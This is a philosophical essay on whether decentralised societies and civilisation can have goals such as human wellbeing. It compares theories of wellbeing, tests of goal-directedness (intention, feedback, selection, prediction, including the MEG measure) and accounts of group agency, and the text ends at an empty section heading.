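# Can a Decentralised Society Have a Goal, and Is Civilisation's Goal Human Wellbeing?

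## The claim and the words it depends on

People often describe economies, nations and civilisations as if they had purposes. A financial journalist writes that the markets want lower interest rates, and a historian writes that civilisation advances towards a better life for everyone. The historian's remark reflects a claim many people defend, that human wellbeing is the goal of civilisation. Yet nobody runs civilisation, and any direction it takes results from billions of people pursuing their own ends. Whether a society like this can have a goal is a question for philosophy and social theory, and the answer depends heavily on what the words mean.

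Writers disagree about whether a decentralised group can be an agent with a goal. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord invited readers to look at humanity "as a group agent", a passage Anders Sandberg (2025) quotes in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*. But in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Ord concedes that "humanity is not a coherent agent". In *On visions of a good future for humanity*, the economist Jakub Growiec (2026) asks what humanity as a whole strives for and assumes the question has an answer. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has written at length on how groups can be agents, says that the bond market is only a network of traders.

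The idea that societies have goals may be recent. In "New Goals for Society?", a chapter in a book on energy and the environment edited by Schurr (1972), the economist Kenneth Boulding called it fairly modern. He said the ancient Greeks left the future to the fates and would have thought it dangerously arrogant for a city to decide what it would be like in a century. This was his impression, and he knew of no thorough history of the idea. Sandberg notes that Plato called a state wise, but a state can be wise without having a goal. By Boulding's time, talk of societal goals was routine. *Growth and Preservation*, Resources for the Future's account of the 1971 forum behind the book, describes energy for economic growth and protection of the environment as two "societal objectives". That phrase could refer to what most Americans wanted, what Congress had put into law, or something else.

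### Processes that nobody directs

A distributed process is a pattern of change, such as the growth of a language or the movement of prices, that many people produce by pursuing their own aims with no one directing the whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) classes humanity as a distributed process because it has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop, which would compare results with a target and correct the difference. According to the paper, humanity's "goals" (the quotation marks are in the original) emerge from interactions between individuals and institutions through culture, markets and the competition of ideas.

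"No one directing the whole" is compatible with many people directing parts of it, as managers do in firms and ministers do in states. Growiec writes that civilisation develops without a "centralized steering wheel": people, companies and heads of state all optimise, but each does so locally, with limited information and reach. It is hard to say what goal, if any, their combined efforts serve.

### Four things "society's goal" can mean

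If a city builds sewers, pipes in clean water and maintains both for a hundred years, a visitor might say that the society's goal is public health. That claim could be true in one sense and false in another, and each sense would need different evidence.

The visitor may be talking about the aims that the city's members share. For example, a survey would show that most residents want to avoid cholera. Christian List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* calls this kind of summary an aggregate attitude. An observer forms it by applying a rule, such as the majority or the average, to what individuals think or want. The individuals need not act together or even see themselves as a group, and a different rule can give a different result. List uses "common attitude" for a stronger case, in which all the members hold the attitude and this is a matter of common awareness. The difference matters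 in practice, because residents who all want sewers may never propose the tax to fund them if each thinks the neighbours don't want sewers.

Much of what people say about markets also summarises individual attitudes. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, one of List's examples, a bet pays one dollar if a given candidate wins. A risk-neutral trader who thinks the candidate has a 0.6 chance of winning expects 60 cents from the bet and will pay up to 60 cents for it. The price therefore reflects the traders' beliefs, although nobody polled them, and "the market expects a win" can be read as only a summary of those beliefs.

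Even when a claim about a group summarises its members' attitudes, it leaves open which members it covers. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, gives the example that Russia believed in 1916 that Rasputin was evil, which is about most Russians, whereas the claim that Russia expected in 1917 that German demands at the Brest-Litovsk peace talks would be milder is about a few diplomats. Similarly, "the city wants clean water" may refer to the residents, the taxpayers or the council's engineers.

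A second possibility is an aim that an institution has declared. Perhaps the council passed an ordinance whose opening lines give the health of the inhabitants as its purpose. The council could have passed it against the wishes of most residents, and later councils could ignore it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, define a goal as "a summary description of what an entity is attempting to achieve", and mention governments that pursue the safety and wellbeing of their citizens. By that definition, the ordinance is not enough to establish a goal, because somebody has to be trying to achieve it. A declaration also does not turn the city into a group agent, which is a group organised to form goals and a picture of the world and to act on them as a unit. Pettigrew argues that a body's rules can settle what it officially believes even when the body has no desires and cannot act,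 and the same seems true of official aims.

Or the visitor may mean the sewers' function, an effect that helps explain why they persist. Suppose that clean water keeps workers alive and their taxes pay for the pipes. Health then helps explain why the sewers are still there, whatever the ordinance says. Now suppose that the sewers survive because the contractors who repair them pay for the mayor's campaigns. The residents are just as healthy, but their health is now a by-product, an effect that plays no part in explaining why the sewers persist. Counting healthy residents can't distinguish the two cases, so finding the function requires looking at what kept the sewers funded.

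The boldest reading is that health is a goal of the process itself. A goal in this sense is a state that a system tends to reach or restore by varying its behaviour, so the evidence has to come from how the system responds to disturbances. An earthquake, for example, might crack the sewers and cause disease to rise. If disease stays high while the city goes on trading and building, health was not a goal of the process. If disease falls again because one district boils its water, another buys from water sellers and a third digs new wells, and if similar recoveries follow other shocks, the visitor has a case, though its strength depends on how strict a test one adopts for having a goal.

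Arguments about civilisation go wrong when they switch between these meanings. For example, someone might argue that nearly everyone wants to live well, so humanity wants people to live well, so history tends that way. The first step is harmless if "humanity wants" only summarises what individuals want. The second step needs a different kind of evidence, and Growiec gives an example of how it can fail. He observes that almost everybody is cautious, yet humanity as a whole "positively loves risk". As he tells it, the Manhattan Project scientists set off the first nuclear explosions despite unresolved concerns that the reaction might ignite the atmosphere. His claim that people always try out every new technology, however dangerous, is surely too sweeping, but one good case is enough to show that what happens can differ from what nearly everyone wants.

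### What wellbeing is

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it, which is narrower than goodness in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Wealth and sewers are means to wellbeing. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing ultimately consists in, and they usually sort the answers into three families.

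Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known hedonist, valued an experience by its intensity and duration. This oddly implies that an oyster with faint pleasures would, if it lived for enough centuries, have a better life than a fulfilled human being who dies at eighty. The most familiar objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974), which would give its user any experiences, indistinguishable from reality. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, apparently because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Hedonists reply that pleasure comes most easily to people absorbed in something else. Hedonism itself may therefore justify the conviction that a novel is worth writing for its own sake, because people with that conviction enjoy life more. If hedonism is correct and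 civilisation's goal is human wellbeing, a civilisation that put everyone into reliable experience machines would have achieved its goal.

Desire theorists say instead that a life goes well when the person actually gets what they want. The view owes much of its popularity to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and choices easy to observe. But satisfying more desires does not always make a life better. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, so that an addict satisfies one more desire each day but is no better off. Desire theorists have therefore given priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires of a fully informed person. John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass at Harvard still troubles many readers. Another objection,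 with roots in Aristotle, is that people want friendship because they think it is good, while the theory says it is good for them because they want it.

The simplest desire theory, which says that wellbeing is getting what you want, risks making the claim impossible to test. If people's choices reveal what they want, then free exchange serves wellbeing almost by definition, regardless of how people live.

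Objective-list theorists hold that things such as knowledge, friendship and health improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Some explain the list by human nature, arguing that what is good for people is what perfects them as human beings. Others rely only on considered judgement. Critics find the theory élitist. One response is a hybrid theory, on which knowledge benefits only people who also enjoy it or want it. Without that condition, a civilisation could serve its members very well even if most of them complained.

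Survey researchers mostly ask about life satisfaction. In the standard question, the Cantril ladder, respondents imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0, and say where they stand now. According to Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* (2026), Gallup typically asks more than 100,000 people in over 140 countries this question each year for its World Poll. The World Happiness Report ranks countries on this answer alone, whereas the makers of broader indexes, such as the UN's Human Development Index, have to choose what to include and how to weight it.

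It is not obvious which theory of wellbeing the ladder fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many researchers who study contentment are assuming some kind of hedonism. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) offers another reading, in which life satisfaction sums up how far a person's life meets their desires about it as a whole. The second reading seems closer to the ladder question, because respondents judge their lives rather than report a feeling. Judgement and feeling also differ in the data, since a high income does more for life satisfaction than for mood. But a score can rise for the wrong reason, because someone who resolved to want only what is trivially easy to get could go straight to the top of the ladder. Ladder scores are best treated as a measurable proxy for the goal. The proxy is reasonable for many purposes, because a person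 who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every theory.

### Whose wellbeing, and how to add it up

Suppose a country of one million people with an average wellbeing score of 7 grows to two million with an average of 5. The average has fallen, but the total has risen from 7 million to 10 million. Whether the country has moved towards human wellbeing depends on which of the two the goal refers to. Sandberg mentions the sum of the inhabitants' wellbeing as one natural candidate for a civilisation's ultimate good, but the published national scores are averages. Anyone who states the goal as a sum and then cites those scores as evidence has switched the goal from the total to the average.

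Multiplying the scores by population does not fix this. Philosophers generally accept that wellbeing can be negative. A life of unending agony, for example, may be worse for the person than no life at all. But the ladder's bottom rung stands for the worst possible life and scores zero, so adding a million lives of agony could never lower the total.

The claim also depends on whether "human" includes people who do not exist yet. Ord's "perspective of humanity" includes about a hundred billion people of the past, the nearly eight billion alive when he wrote, and all future generations. Korinek and Balwit describe the goals of society in terms of the welfare of everyone a decision affects, which could be a much smaller group. The choice changes what counts as success. For example, leaving coal in the ground for later generations, a case Sandberg takes from nineteenth-century debate, may make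 living people worse off but increase total wellbeing over time. The word "human" excludes other animals, even though most philosophers think a single account of wellbeing covers them too. It also excludes any wellbeing a civilisation might have apart from that of its members.

### What counts as civilisation

Historians use "civilisation" for particular societies with cities, irrigation and a division of labour, and moralists have used it to set their own society above the barbarians. Sandberg rejects both senses because they imply approval, and the first also because it is too narrow. He defines a civilisation as a "cohesive, long-range (social) structure" whose parts stay closely coordinated over great distances and long periods, and which changes its environment in an organised way for lasting, systematic reasons. Chinese civilisation qualifies through institutions such as the imperial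 examinations. Japan qualifies across the Meiji Restoration even though its institutions changed, because he requires only enough coherence to keep acting. He admits that it is debatable whether humanity as a whole is coordinated enough to qualify today.

Sandberg's definition of civilisation is too generous for testing whether civilisation has a goal. Something that acts in an organised way for lasting reasons is already close to having goals, and Sandberg says that a civilisation must by definition do some long-range planning. A safer definition, which assumes less, is that civilisation is the worldwide, long-lasting web of institutions, knowledge and exchange that people share. This leaves open whether the web is organised enough to aim at anything.

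The first step in testing the claim is to decide what counts as having a goal and whether civilisation is an agent. The second is to state the goal exactly and check that many people's aims can form a single goal. The third is to examine the mechanisms, starting with what decentralised exchange maximises and whether anything keeps the process directed at wellbeing. The last is to consider the historical record, rival goals such as power and growth, and the choice of means.

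## Choosing a test for having a goal

Whether behaviour counts as goal-directed depends on the definition, so the first step is to choose one. Philosophers and scientists have offered four main tests. The strictest requires a system to represent an end and act to achieve it. One looser test requires only that a system corrects its own errors, and another that it exists because of its effects. The loosest counts a system as having a goal if describing it that way helps an observer predict what it will do. It is best to choose a test before looking at the evidence, since otherwise a writer can pick whichever one gives the answer they hoped for.

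### Intention

On the intention test, a system has a goal only if something in it represents an end and acts to bring it about. A woman who walks to the station to catch a train passes, since she has the train in mind and would stay at home if she heard about a strike. The test is close to what *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls the standard theory of agency, on which an agent is something capable of actions that are explained by mental states such as goals. The test is good at separating aims from accidents. If the woman drops a glove and it keeps a stranger's hand warm, warming strangers was not her goal.

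Critics usually complain that the test leaves too much out. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau treats a woodpecker hunting for grubs as an obvious case of a goal-directed system, and most people would agree without first settling what a woodpecker's brain represents. He also includes the system that keeps the concentration of water in a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent, in which the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. It is hard to find anything in that system that represents the goal. Defenders of the test can reply that such systems only behave as if they had goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) note in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that some writers say this about thermostats.

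To pass this test, a society must have something that represents its goal, and the separate intentions of its members are not enough. A parliament might represent that goal if it qualifies as a group agent, but a language has nothing that represents a goal.

### Feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose by behaviour alone. They called behaviour purposeful when an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense, but a clock is not, because its hands move towards no final condition, even though a clockmaker built it for a purpose. A gun is not purposeful either, because people can fire it at random.

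The torpedo differs from the clock in having negative feedback. Signals from the target show how far off course the torpedo is, and its steering reduces the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues allowed for actions too quick to correct midway, such as a snake's strike at a frog, but held that some signal from the goal must direct the behaviour at some point. Positive feedback, as in an amplifier, adds to a signal rather than correcting an error. Many social feedback loops are positive. In a bank run, frightened depositors withdraw their money, which weakens the bank and frightens more depositors. The run has a predictable end, but no part of it works to reduce an error.

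Negative feedback can also overshoot. When a patient with disease of the cerebellum lifts a glass of water to drink, their hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. A process that keeps missing a state may therefore still be directed at it.

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, proposed two marks of goal-directed behaviour, which Bedau sets out. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to keep it from that state. The body's control of water in the blood shows both. Drinking raises the concentration of water and sweating lowers it, and each time the kidneys and muscles adjust their activity until it is back near 90 per cent.

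A marble in a bowl also shows both marks. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a nudge, but nobody thinks it is trying to get there. If the marble counted as goal-directed, so would almost everything that settles into an equilibrium, and Nagel admitted that the concept would then be superfluous.

Nagel and others looked for an extra condition that would exclude the marble, but Bedau argues that every candidate fails. Requiring at least two independent variables to govern the system excludes a simple pendulum but admits one hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces admits a pendulum that has a steel bob and a magnet under it. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the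 concentration of water.

Nagel later proposed that the balance must depend on how the system is built and not just on the laws of nature. He had in mind the governor on a steam engine, which stops regulating the engine's speed once it is disconnected. But the marble's return also depends on how its system is built, since the marble would not return if the bowl were broken. Requiring the system to be complex does not fix the test either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose rubber band warms and cools with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum.

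His own explanation is that the marble's motion does no good to anything. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the same motion would serve a goal, because balance is good for the animal. People taking an interest in the marble is not enough, because the behaviour must benefit something with interests of its own. A person or a plant has such interests, but the whirlpool in a draining bath does not.

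This is a plausible account of what the marble lacks, but it is awkward for testing whether civilisation aims at wellbeing. If a process has to benefit someone before it counts as having a goal, then evidence that civilisation benefits people is used to show both that it has a goal and what that goal is. It is cleaner to look for Nagel's two marks first and to ask separately who benefits.

### Selection

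In 1976, the philosopher Larry Wright defined the function of X as Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. Wright's "because" covers a designer's choice as well as natural selection, so the definition works for thermostats too. It can be turned into a test for goals by asking whether a system's parts or practices are there because they bring about a certain state.

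Christopher Boorse, another philosopher, replied with a counterexample. A scientist notices gas leaking from a broken hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the break. Wright's formula therefore implies that the break is there in order to release gas, which is absurd.

A common fix is to require that later copies of a thing exist because earlier ones had the effect. Hearts meet this requirement, but the break in the hose does not. Social practices can meet it too, since firms and governments imitate each other, but somebody has to show that the imitation happened and that the effect was the reason for it. The social theorist Jon Elster accused many of his colleagues of skipping this step.

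Even a successful demonstration applies to only one practice. Tax offices persist because they raise revenue, while tax advisers persist because they reduce it. These two functions don't obviously combine into a goal of the economy.

### Prediction

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an observer may attribute beliefs and goals to anything if doing so is a good way to predict it. He called this the intentional stance, and *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes his description of it as treating a thing "as if it were a rational agent". The alternative is the physical stance, predicting the thing from its make-up and the laws of physics.

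Orseau and colleagues compare the two stances on three examples. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a falling stone, which "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" and "it tries to keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. For the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the description in terms of a goal is clearly better, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

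Korinek and Balwit use a similar test and point out that the answer can depend on the situation. A robot is worth describing as an agent while it is operating, but as a piece of metal when somebody recycles it. Their test also applies to firms and universities.

Dennett himself raised the standard worry about the prediction test. One could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and this would predict its behaviour perfectly. He answered that the attribution gives the observer no new predictive power. The test should therefore count something as having a goal only if attributing the goal predicts its behaviour better, or with less effort, than a description without goals.

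### Measuring how well a goal fits

Several researchers have expressed that comparison mathematically. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds that a system is an agent or a "device". A device description is a rule that links inputs to outputs, while an agent description is a goal together with the actions that would best achieve it. The observer records what the system does and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the agent descriptions as a group gave the recorded behaviour a probability of 0.03, and the device descriptions 0.01, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75.

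They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of the balloons as its goal, while a device could react only to its last move and what was in the next square. Some paths fitted an agent better, and others, such as following the walls, fitted a device better. A triangle could switch from one balloon to another and still count as an agent if it rarely did so. But the verdicts depend on the observer's list of goals. For example, a triangle that always headed for an empty corner would match none of the four.

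MacDermott and colleagues measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to one particular goal. Their simplest case is a mouse that smells cheese on its left or its right and goes one way or the other. For a single choice like this, the definition comes to:

MEG(U) = max over β of E[ln p_β(d | s)] − ln(1/n)

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. U is the goal under test, written as a score for each outcome, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The situation is s, the mouse's choice is d, and n is the number of options. The term p_β(d | s) is the probability that an agent pursuing U with skill β would choose d in situation s. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β rises it picks the best option more reliably. E is the average over what the mouse actually does. MEG measures how much better than a random guess we can predict the mouse's choices by assuming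 it pursues U, using whichever skill level predicts them best.

With two options, a random guess scores ln(1/2), or −0.69. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best goal-based prediction scores −0.50, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. If it always heads for the cheese, its goal-directedness is 0.69, the highest possible. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the definition allows β to be negative and the cheese's location still predicts what the mouse does. A high score therefore shows that behaviour depends on an outcome, but whether the mouse seeks or avoids that outcome needs a separate check.

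Now suppose a lamp always warms the side where the cheese is. A mouse that always goes to the cheese also goes to the warmth, so "get cheese" and "get warm" both score 0.69. Watching the mouse for longer would not separate the two goals, so we need to move the lamp at random. If the mouse keeps following the cheese, the score for warmth falls to zero.

Moving the lamp doesn't settle exactly what the goal is. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it would accept cream cheese, and whether its real goal is to stave off hunger. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal.

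In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a simulated traveller crossed a grid to reach a goal area, which the researchers enlarged from one square to four. As the area grew, the score for the true goal fell, because more kinds of behaviour would have succeeded. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the traveller headed for the nearest goal squares, so "reach the nearest squares" fitted its path better than "reach the goal area". Similarly, someone who finds that an economy improves human wellbeing should check whether "the wellbeing of people with money to spend" fits the economy's record better.

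They also prove a theorem about intermediate steps. If a system affects wellbeing only through income, for example, it will look at least as directed at income as at wellbeing. It could look more directed at wellbeing only in cases where it can affect wellbeing without going through income.

McGregor and colleagues show how permissive the prediction test becomes without such checks. They treat a goal as an event that a system acts to make as likely as possible, given beliefs that an observer attributes to it, and they prove that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. If a system's behaviour contains no randomness, there is even an interpretation that makes this behaviour the only optimal choice, because the system "believes" that doing anything else would permanently ruin its chances of reaching the goal. So nobody can identify the agents just by checking which systems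 act optimally for some goal. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such trivial interpretations would ever be useful, but their framework provides no way to rank them below sensible ones.

One remedy is to look at what a system would do if its actions had different effects. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses causal models to define agency formally. *Discovering Agents*, an account of the same work, illustrates the idea with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, whereas a plumber trying to reduce the flow would fetch a bigger one.

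None of this is easy to apply to a society. Calculating MEG requires trying out different behaviours in the same environment, which is impossible for historical events such as the Industrial Revolution. Having many agents adds to the difficulty. When Rajcic and Søgaard put a second mouse in the maze, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. They conclude that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system and is never an objective quantity. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) reaches a similar view by a different route, arguing that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary and what the observer takes its goal to be.

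These arguments are sound, but they do not make the verdicts arbitrary. Two people can still find out which goal fits a system best, but only once they agree on the system's boundary, what to measure and which goals to compare.

### A capped price under each test

Suppose a town's bakers bake 100 loaves a day and sell them for two coins each, and 100 people want a loaf at that price. The government then caps the price at one coin. Now 150 people want a loaf, but the bakers still bake 100. Queues form outside the shops, some bakers switch to cheaper flour, and some customers secretly pay the baker an extra coin.

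These changes do much of what a higher price would have done. If everyone values an hour of their time at one coin, the queue will lengthen until the wait is about an hour, and fifty people will give up. A buyer then spends two coins' worth of money and time on a loaf, the same as before the cap. The market appears to have the goal of balance, a state in which people try to buy as many loaves as there are for sale.

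On the intention test, the market has no such goal. The customers want bread and the bakers want a living, and nobody is trying to balance anything. If a bakers' guild met every week, compared the length of the queues with the number of loaves, and told its members how much to take in side payments, there would be such a goal, but it would belong to the guild and not to the market.

The market does well on the feedback test. The cap disturbed the balance, and the town restored it in several ways. If the police stop side payments, the queues should grow, which is the kind of substitution Nagel meant by plasticity. Empty shelves also serve as an error signal, because customers who find them come earlier the next day. It would count against the market having this goal if 150 people kept arriving at the same hour every morning, fifty kept going home without bread, and nobody came earlier, paid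 extra or accepted a worse loaf.

A sceptic will say that this market returns to balance only as a marble settles in a bowl, without having a goal. On Bedau's diagnosis, whether the market has a goal depends on whether restoring the balance benefits anyone. The case is mixed, because a side payment benefits the baker who takes it, while an hour in a queue takes up the customer's time and benefits no one.

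The selection test gives yet another result. Suppose that under the cap, bakers who buy cheap flour stay in business and those who insist on good flour close. The use of cheap flour then persists because it keeps bakeries solvent, and the balance between buyers and loaves is a by-product. To show that balance is the function, we would need evidence that it helped the practices spread. For example, other towns might have copied the custom of queueing from dawn because it matched customers to loaves, and dropped customs that didn't.

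The prediction test gives the least clear result. If we assume that the market will find its way back to balance, we can predict that a ban on side payments will lengthen the queues. But we can predict the same thing from the equally simple observation that people who cannot pay more money will wait longer instead. As with the thermostat, a description without a goal works as well as one with a goal. The goal would be worth including if people who reasoned from it predicted new ways around the rules, such as bakers selling a loaf only with an overpriced cake, before people who studied the bakers and customers one by one.

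The test is more useful for comparing goals. "Make the bakers rich" predicts the cheap flour and the side payments but not the queues, which earn the bakers nothing. "Feed the hungriest" does worse, since the bread goes to whoever has time or money to spare. Balance fits better than either, so even the loosest test doesn't support the idea that this market aims at the town's wellbeing.

### Are markets optimisation processes?

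People who hesitate to say that markets have goals often call them optimisation processes instead, meaning processes that push some quantity towards a maximum or minimum. The argument is that markets produce highly ordered results that no participant chose. When an adjustment is blocked in one place, it reappears somewhere else, as it did in the bread queue.

Critics answer that a rising quantity does not show that anything is optimising it. National income may go up every year without being what the economy maximises. A purely mathematical definition of an optimisation process is also very broad. It includes the marble, and even water running downhill, because the water lowers its potential energy.

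One proposed test is whether the target can change while the mechanism stays the same. Natural selection passes, because the same process that thickens fur in a cold climate thins it in a warm one. Markets also pass, because if people come to prefer lentils to beef, the same search for profit moves land from cattle to lentils. Water does not clearly fail, since it also runs to a new low point if someone reshapes the ground.

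For claims about wellbeing, what sets a system's target matters more than which test for having a goal we choose. In a market, what people are willing and able to pay sets the target, so a starving village with no money gives landowners no market incentive to grow food for it. Someone can therefore accept that markets are optimisation processes and still deny that they optimise human wellbeing.

### How the choice settles disputes in advance

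Much of the disagreement about whether societies have goals comes from the choice of test. An economist who uses the prediction test and a philosopher who uses the intention test could agree on every fact about the bread queue and still disagree about whether the society has a goal.

Under the looser tests, even an academic field can have a goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats mathematics as an entity with the goal of producing new mathematics, although nobody set this goal and it is unclear who belongs to the field. Retired mathematicians, for example, may or may not count. The paper infers the goal from how mathematicians behave, and it concedes that such attributions "may be rather subjective". It also says that one goal of mathematics is to discover mathematical truths. This is a slightly different goal, since a field that spent all its time checking old proofs would help establish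 what is true but produce very little new mathematics. To decide between the two goals, one would need to know what mathematicians do when they conflict.

The same paper mentions Nicolas Bourbaki, a group that could pass the stricter test. Bourbaki was the pen name of a collective of mathematicians, formed in France in the mid-1930s, who set out to formulate modern mathematics rigorously and abstractly. They met regularly and criticised every draft together. Unlike mathematics as a whole, the group had a way of deciding what it was trying to do.

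If having a goal requires a decision procedure, civilisation probably doesn't have one. If it requires only that some goal fits the behaviour, civilisation has one, but so does a lectern. Neither result depends on historical evidence. The feedback test is the best starting point because the historical record could support or undermine the claim that civilisation has a particular goal. Applying it means naming the goal state in advance, finding occasions when something pushed civilisation away from that state, and checking whether people restored it by different means. The prediction test can then help compare that state with narrower rivals, such as income or the wellbeing of the rich.

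The intention test still matters in practice because people can sometimes persuade a parliament to change its goal. They can't reason with a bread queue, so to get a different result they have to change the cap, the supply of flour or what the customers can afford.

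## Deciding whether a society or civilisation is an agent

The next step is to decide whether the society is a group agent. A society can pass the feedback test without being one, as the bread market arguably did. If it is a group agent, an observer can examine the decisions it makes, but otherwise the evidence about its goal has to come from the way many people's actions combine. People usually go wrong by inferring an agent from an impressive result, or by attributing a government's actions to the whole society.

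### What any agent needs

Philip Pettit and Christian List developed a detailed account of group agency. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes an agent of any kind as something that has goals, forms representations of its surroundings, and reliably acts on both across varied situations. His example is a simple robot that stands fallen objects upright. It detects any bottle or glass lying on its side and adjusts its movements to the object's size, shape and position. The robot might misjudge a bottle's position in odd lighting or knock a cup off the table, but it still counts as an agent because it only has to be reliable in normal conditions.

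A sunflower turns to follow the sun, but Pettit thinks it implausible to call it an agent, because it copes only with changes in the sun's angle. He leaves to intuition how much variety a system must cope with to count as an agent, so there will be borderline cases.

People can act together without being a group agent. Suppose that strangers on a beach see a child drowning, form a human chain and save her. They share a goal and a plan, but Pettit says that nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what helpful people would come up with. A lifeboat crew, by contrast, has procedures for choosing a plan, so there is usually a fact about what it would do in a different emergency.

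### How people become a group agent

Flexibility of this kind is one of Pettit's five elements. Another is that members knowingly go along with what the group requires of them. Ants and bees can form a colony that acts like a single agent because each insect responds more or less mechanically. Pettit doubts that people could form a group agent this way, since we regard our contributions to a group as actions we can answer for. Members need not share the group's aims, or even join willingly. A worker who takes a factory job to avoid starving still counts as a member, provided she foresees that her work contributes to what the company does.

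Members also need a way to settle which goals and beliefs they will act on. Following Thomas Hobbes, Pettit suggests that the simplest way is to authorise a spokesperson, whose words determine what the group wants and believes rather than report attitudes it already had. If a company's sole director announces that the company will stop selling cigarettes, that becomes the company's intention because the staff have agreed to act on what the director says.

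Few groups have a dictator, so most have to form their positions through votes, committees and rules. Simple majority voting is not enough, because it can commit a group to inconsistent judgments. Members therefore need a way to notice a conflict and decide which judgment to give up. The group's resulting position on a particular question may differ from what most members think, which is why Pettit says that a group agent has a mind of its own.

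The last element is the capacity to make and keep commitments. Someone who says he intends to repay a loan, and then doesn't, can plead that he misread his own intentions or changed his mind. A group cannot use the first excuse, because its authorised voice created the intention by stating it. It can also give up the second excuse by making a pledge, and it has a reason to keep the pledge if being trusted is valuable enough. Pettit thinks any group with the other four elements will have this capacity too.

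The five elements explain why Pettit regards the bond market as only a network of traders. Suppose a government announces large tax cuts, traders sell its bonds, and newspapers report that the market has punished the government. Each trader may have sold simply to avoid a loss. None of them agreed to take part in a plan to discipline ministers, and there was no central body that could have decided against punishing them. The finance minister might get a promise from a bank, but nobody can promise on behalf of the market that borrowing costs will fall if the government drops the tax cuts.

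### Could a loosely organised society have ends?

In *Societies as group agents* (*Inquiry*, 2023), the philosopher Michelle Dyke argues that an entire society could be an agent. Most defenders of group agency had focused on bodies with formal structures, such as states and corporations. Dyke extends the idea to looser groups, such as a society trying to flatten the curve of an epidemic. Its members need not share that aim. Someone who cares only about profit might sell protective equipment at a high price and still help flatten the curve.

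Dyke answers three objections by drawing on functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a goal is the role it plays rather than what it is made of. One objection is that society's ends are redundant, because everything about a group depends on facts about its members. A functionalist can accept this dependence and still find the group's end useful in explanations. A complete list of who stayed at home and who sold masks would account for the fall in infections, but we couldn't tell from it whether infections would still have fallen if different people had done different things. Economists often explain events at several levels. A recession can close a factory, for instance, even though the recession consists of what people do. Dyke refers to the economy only to make this point about causes, and says she is not claiming that it is an agent or has ends.

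Another objection is that a society does not control its own behaviour, since its members do everything. But a person's behaviour also depends on brain cells that the person does not direct individually, and functionalists still accept that people act. A critic may also say that a society only behaves as if it had goals. Functionalists reply that having a goal is just having a state that plays the full role of a goal.

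These replies show that a loosely organised society could have ends, but not that any particular society does. In an epidemic, people tend to stay at home when infections rise and go out again when they fall. This could hold infections roughly steady even if everyone was thinking only of their own risk. Infections would settle where fear of catching the disease balanced boredom and lost wages, and that level might be far too high for the hospitals. The society's behaviour would then fit the goal "keep infections tolerable to the people who might catch them" better than "flatten the curve". If infections stayed low enough for the hospitals to handle only because ministers closed the bars, that would be evidence of an aim of the state, which Pettit already accepts as an agent.

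### Results that need no group mind

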